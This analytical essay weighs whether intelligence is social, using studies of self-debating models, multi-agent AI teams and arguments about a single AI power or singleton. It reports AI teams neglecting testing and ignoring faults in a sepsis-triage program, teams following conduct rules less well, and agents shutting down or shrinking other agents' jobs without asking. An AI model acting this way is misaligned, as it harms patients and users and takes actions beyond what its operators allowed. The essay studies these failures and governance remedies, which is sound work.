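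To test whether conversation improves reasoning or only accompanies it, the researchers took a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and looked for patterns in its internal activity that usually occur in conversations. They chose one associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and added it to the model's activity while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. (A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. When they subtracted the pattern instead, accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent.

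So the style of reasoning affects the answers, at least in one small model on one kind of puzzle. It is less clear that conversation is the important part. People say "oh" when they notice a mistake even when they are alone, and the altered model checked its results about six more times per puzzle. When Kim and colleagues amplified a random conversational pattern, accuracy rose only about 4 percentage points more than when they amplified a random pattern unrelated to conversation. On the other hand, they estimate that checking and similar habits explain only about a fifth of the improvement.

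They also trained a small model on the puzzles, rewarding it only for correct, properly formatted answers. Over 250 rounds its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent, and it began to question and contradict itself without being rewarded for it. In another test, some models first studied worked solutions written as dialogues, while others studied solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 rounds of training, the dialogue group scored 38 per cent and the monologue group 28 per cent. The gap was wider with a second model, which scored 40 per cent with dialogues and 18 per cent with monologues after 150 rounds. But a version of the first model that had studied neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the dialogue group.

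### Does that make intelligence social?

Kim and colleagues take no position on whether such reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion, but Evans and colleagues conclude that robust reasoning is a social process even within a single mind.

This wider claim undermines the conclusion they draw from it. If one model that argues with itself counts as a society, a single superintelligence that argued with itself would too. "Intelligence is social" would then be true of the very machine they think will probably never exist. The experiments may even be evidence for such a machine, since a model that can criticise its own reasoning has less need of outside critics.

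A real group still has an advantage over a model imitating one, because its members know different things. A model can imitate a doctor who doubts the diagnosis, but it can't reproduce what only the patient's sister saw.

Copies of one model usually lack this advantage too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that debate between models can reduce errors in arithmetic and factual questions, but that using different underlying models was critical to the gains from one method of discussion and voting. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared two kinds of groups of six simulated citizens: those that debated an issue and those whose members reasoned alone. For five of the six models tested, the average number of agents on each side differed by no more than half an agent between the two kinds of group. The study measured opinions, not accuracy, but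 it suggests that a conversation among copies can look lively and still change the balance of opinion little on average.

### When more agents help

Studies of AI teams show more directly how dividing the work helps or hurts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The teams had the same tools as the single agents and a similar overall limit on steps.

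In financial analysis, where several agents could search different sources at once, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63 per cent of the time and a single agent 35 per cent. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The worst team succeeded 17 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the single agent. The single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe and placing the stones. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third had anything useful to do.

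Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, better AI will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though companies will presumably then give them harder ones. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and its formula explains only 37 per cent of the variation in performance. But a more recent paper, *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), also found limits to the benefits of teams. As teams made up of copies of one model grew, their accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, most sharply on reasoning tasks.

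A very large team can still be worthwhile if the problem is hard enough. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, all running on one internal model, found the company's solution about 88 hours after the first agents started work. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). That is roughly 48,000 tokens for each message sent, so the agents did most of their work privately.

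OpenAI asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Its staff later used another AI tool to collect the best findings from each group and pass them on to the others. They also moved agents from other problems and replaced the model with a better version partway through. This comes close to the society that Evans and colleagues have in mind, with deliberate disagreement. But one company chose the question, set up the disagreement and could have stopped the work at any time.

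### Nine copies that behaved worse than one

A team of identical copies can behave quite differently from a single copy, even on the same task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that, across 12 tasks, AI teams met business goals better than single agents but followed rules of conduct less well.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching that many cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to decide which target to miss. The researchers compared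 a single agent with a manager and eight programmers running on the same model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. With two older models the gap was 5 points or less. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. An operator who had tested only single agents could not have predicted either result.

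Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, and those who found a fault more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across the models, a single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In the news task, this explanation held consistently for only one model.

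Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent responsibility for safety and authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down what a safe system had to do. The team behaved more like one responsible agent when it had better institutions, which supports Evans and colleagues' argument that AI needs roles and rules as well as well-behaved individual models. The result also shows that a million copies with one goal and one owner would not automatically act as one mind.

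### One agent for everyone, or one each?

The number of goals rises when each person has their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everybody, in four settings where people had to share something, including a computing budget and a clinic's calendar.

The single agent did better than the teams in all four cases. When researchers shared a computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for one agent. Larger teams also had more idle members. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents running on some other companies' models often shut down or shrank their neighbours' jobs without asking.

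At the clinic, the agents had to make room for urgent appointments by moving routine ones. When the facts about a patient arrived in several calls, the Opus 5 team succeeded in 70 per cent of cases and the single agent in 85 per cent. In 57 per cent of the team's failures, the agent handling the case already had every relevant fact, so missing information was not the main problem.

Better instructions overcame some of these failures, so having many goals doesn't always require one decision-maker. With stricter instructions about booking, the clinic team reached 95 per cent, better than the single agent without those instructions. The smaller budget-sharing teams also beat the single agent when a team leader was told to rank jobs by value. That setting was scored on the total value of the work, so a researcher whose job came last might still prefer their own agent. But in the setting with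 personal assistants, where success meant honouring one user's special request, the single agent still did about twice as well.

Some of this may soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents to cooperate instead of relying on written instructions. If they succeed, teams of agents could become more effective, which would matter as much to a company with a million copies as to a society with a million owners.

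### Are policies against a single superintelligence misdirected?

The counts differ widely across these examples.

| | Processes | Goals | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model arguing with itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The software team of Srinivasan and colleagues | 9 | 1 shared task | 1 |
| The Navier–Stokes group at OpenAI | About 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Patients' agents in the study by Paliskara and colleagues | 17 to 52 | 1 per patient | Many users, but one model supplier |
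| The future society of Evans and colleagues | Up to trillions | Many | Not stated |

The gap in the bottom row matters for policy. Evans and colleagues' complaint about misdirected policies is a good objection to a policy that applies only to one machine thinking alone. It doesn't answer people who fear that one company, government or set of goals will control most of the world's intelligence, because any of these could control trillions of processes.

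The number of owners is also hard to count, because two people can give their agents quite different goals while one supplier can still alter or withdraw the model that both agents run on. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, otherwise unrelated customers lost them at the same moment. If a handful of companies supplied the models for a trillion agents, the society would have a trillion processes and billions of users, but only a handful of owners in the stronger sense of those who can alter or withdraw the models.

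Evans and colleagues want power to be divided. They propose that government AI systems with explicit values, such as fairness and due process, should check the systems of private firms and of other branches of government. They compare this to a courtroom, where "judge" and "jury" are roles that work whoever fills them. But this arrangement needs several goals and several independent owners, and having many processes guarantees neither. Somebody has to create and protect the division, probably with rules against too much concentration of power. Such rules would overlap with many of the policies that people worried about a single superintelligence would support.

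Shared blind spots could also defeat these checks, for instance if a labour department audited a company's hiring software using the same model the software is built on. A different model would be safer, as it was in the experiments on debate.

A plural system may still be harmful. In *From AGI to ASI*, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large human organisations and list large groups of agents as one of four routes to it. A policy that measured only individual models would miss that route. On this point, Evans and colleagues are right that the picture of a single machine misleads regulators, and the sepsis experiment is good evidence for their claim.

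Their claim that people will remain part of these institutions is less convincing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will mix people and AI, and that others will consist only of agents where agents are cheaper or faster. An agent-only institution could still have many goals and owners, but its human owners might struggle to follow what it was doing.

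### Could competition end in a single power?

Even if the growing intelligence has many owners at first, that may not last. Tomasik thinks a gradual transition could produce many AI systems of similar ability that keep a balance of power for a while. In the long run, he expects a "singleton", a single power with no rivals. He thinks either one faction will win or the factions will reach a stable agreement, and he argues that competition won't return after that.

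His argument depends on competition being easier to end than to restart. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a divided world comes under a single power, and that a single power never breaks up. The chance that one has formed is then 63 per cent after a century and very close to 100 per cent after a thousand years. But if a single power also has a 1 per cent chance of breaking up each year, the world will be divided half the time in the long run. If the yearly chance of breaking up is 0.1 per cent, a single power will exist about 91 per cent of the time.

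Human empires have often broken up, but Tomasik argues that an AI power would last longer because a computer system can make its servants want to obey, while a king can't reprogram his. The system would still face the threat of outside attack, but not of rebellion.

This is plausible, but a power made of obedient parts can still be unstable. The copies in the sepsis experiment didn't rebel, yet together they built something different from what one copy would have built alone. Copies can also conflict simply because of their instructions. In a test by Anthropic, three copies of one model each received orders to translate the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Paliskara and colleagues cite this as evidence that agents with incompatible goals can easily end up in a turf war. A single power would have to keep its orders consistent across billions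 of copies, though better training and clearer lines of authority might well make that possible.

A power based on agreement would be even less secure. Tomasik concedes that cooperation among factions that still disagree could break down. Such a power would have many owners and goals but one procedure for making decisions, like a federation of states. It would also face the difficulty that List and Pettit found in courts and parties that vote.

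If leaks keep rivals close together, as Hanson expects, the yearly chance of a single power emerging might be 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, which gives only about a 10 per cent chance within a century. But if AI greatly speeds up research and war, as it might, a century could contain far more opportunities for one side to win than past centuries did.

Tomasik could be right and so could Evans and colleagues, because he writes mainly about who holds power and they write mainly about how thinking gets done. Even if intelligence grows "like a city", as Evans and colleagues expect, one party could still hold power over it, as one mayor can govern a city of ten million people.
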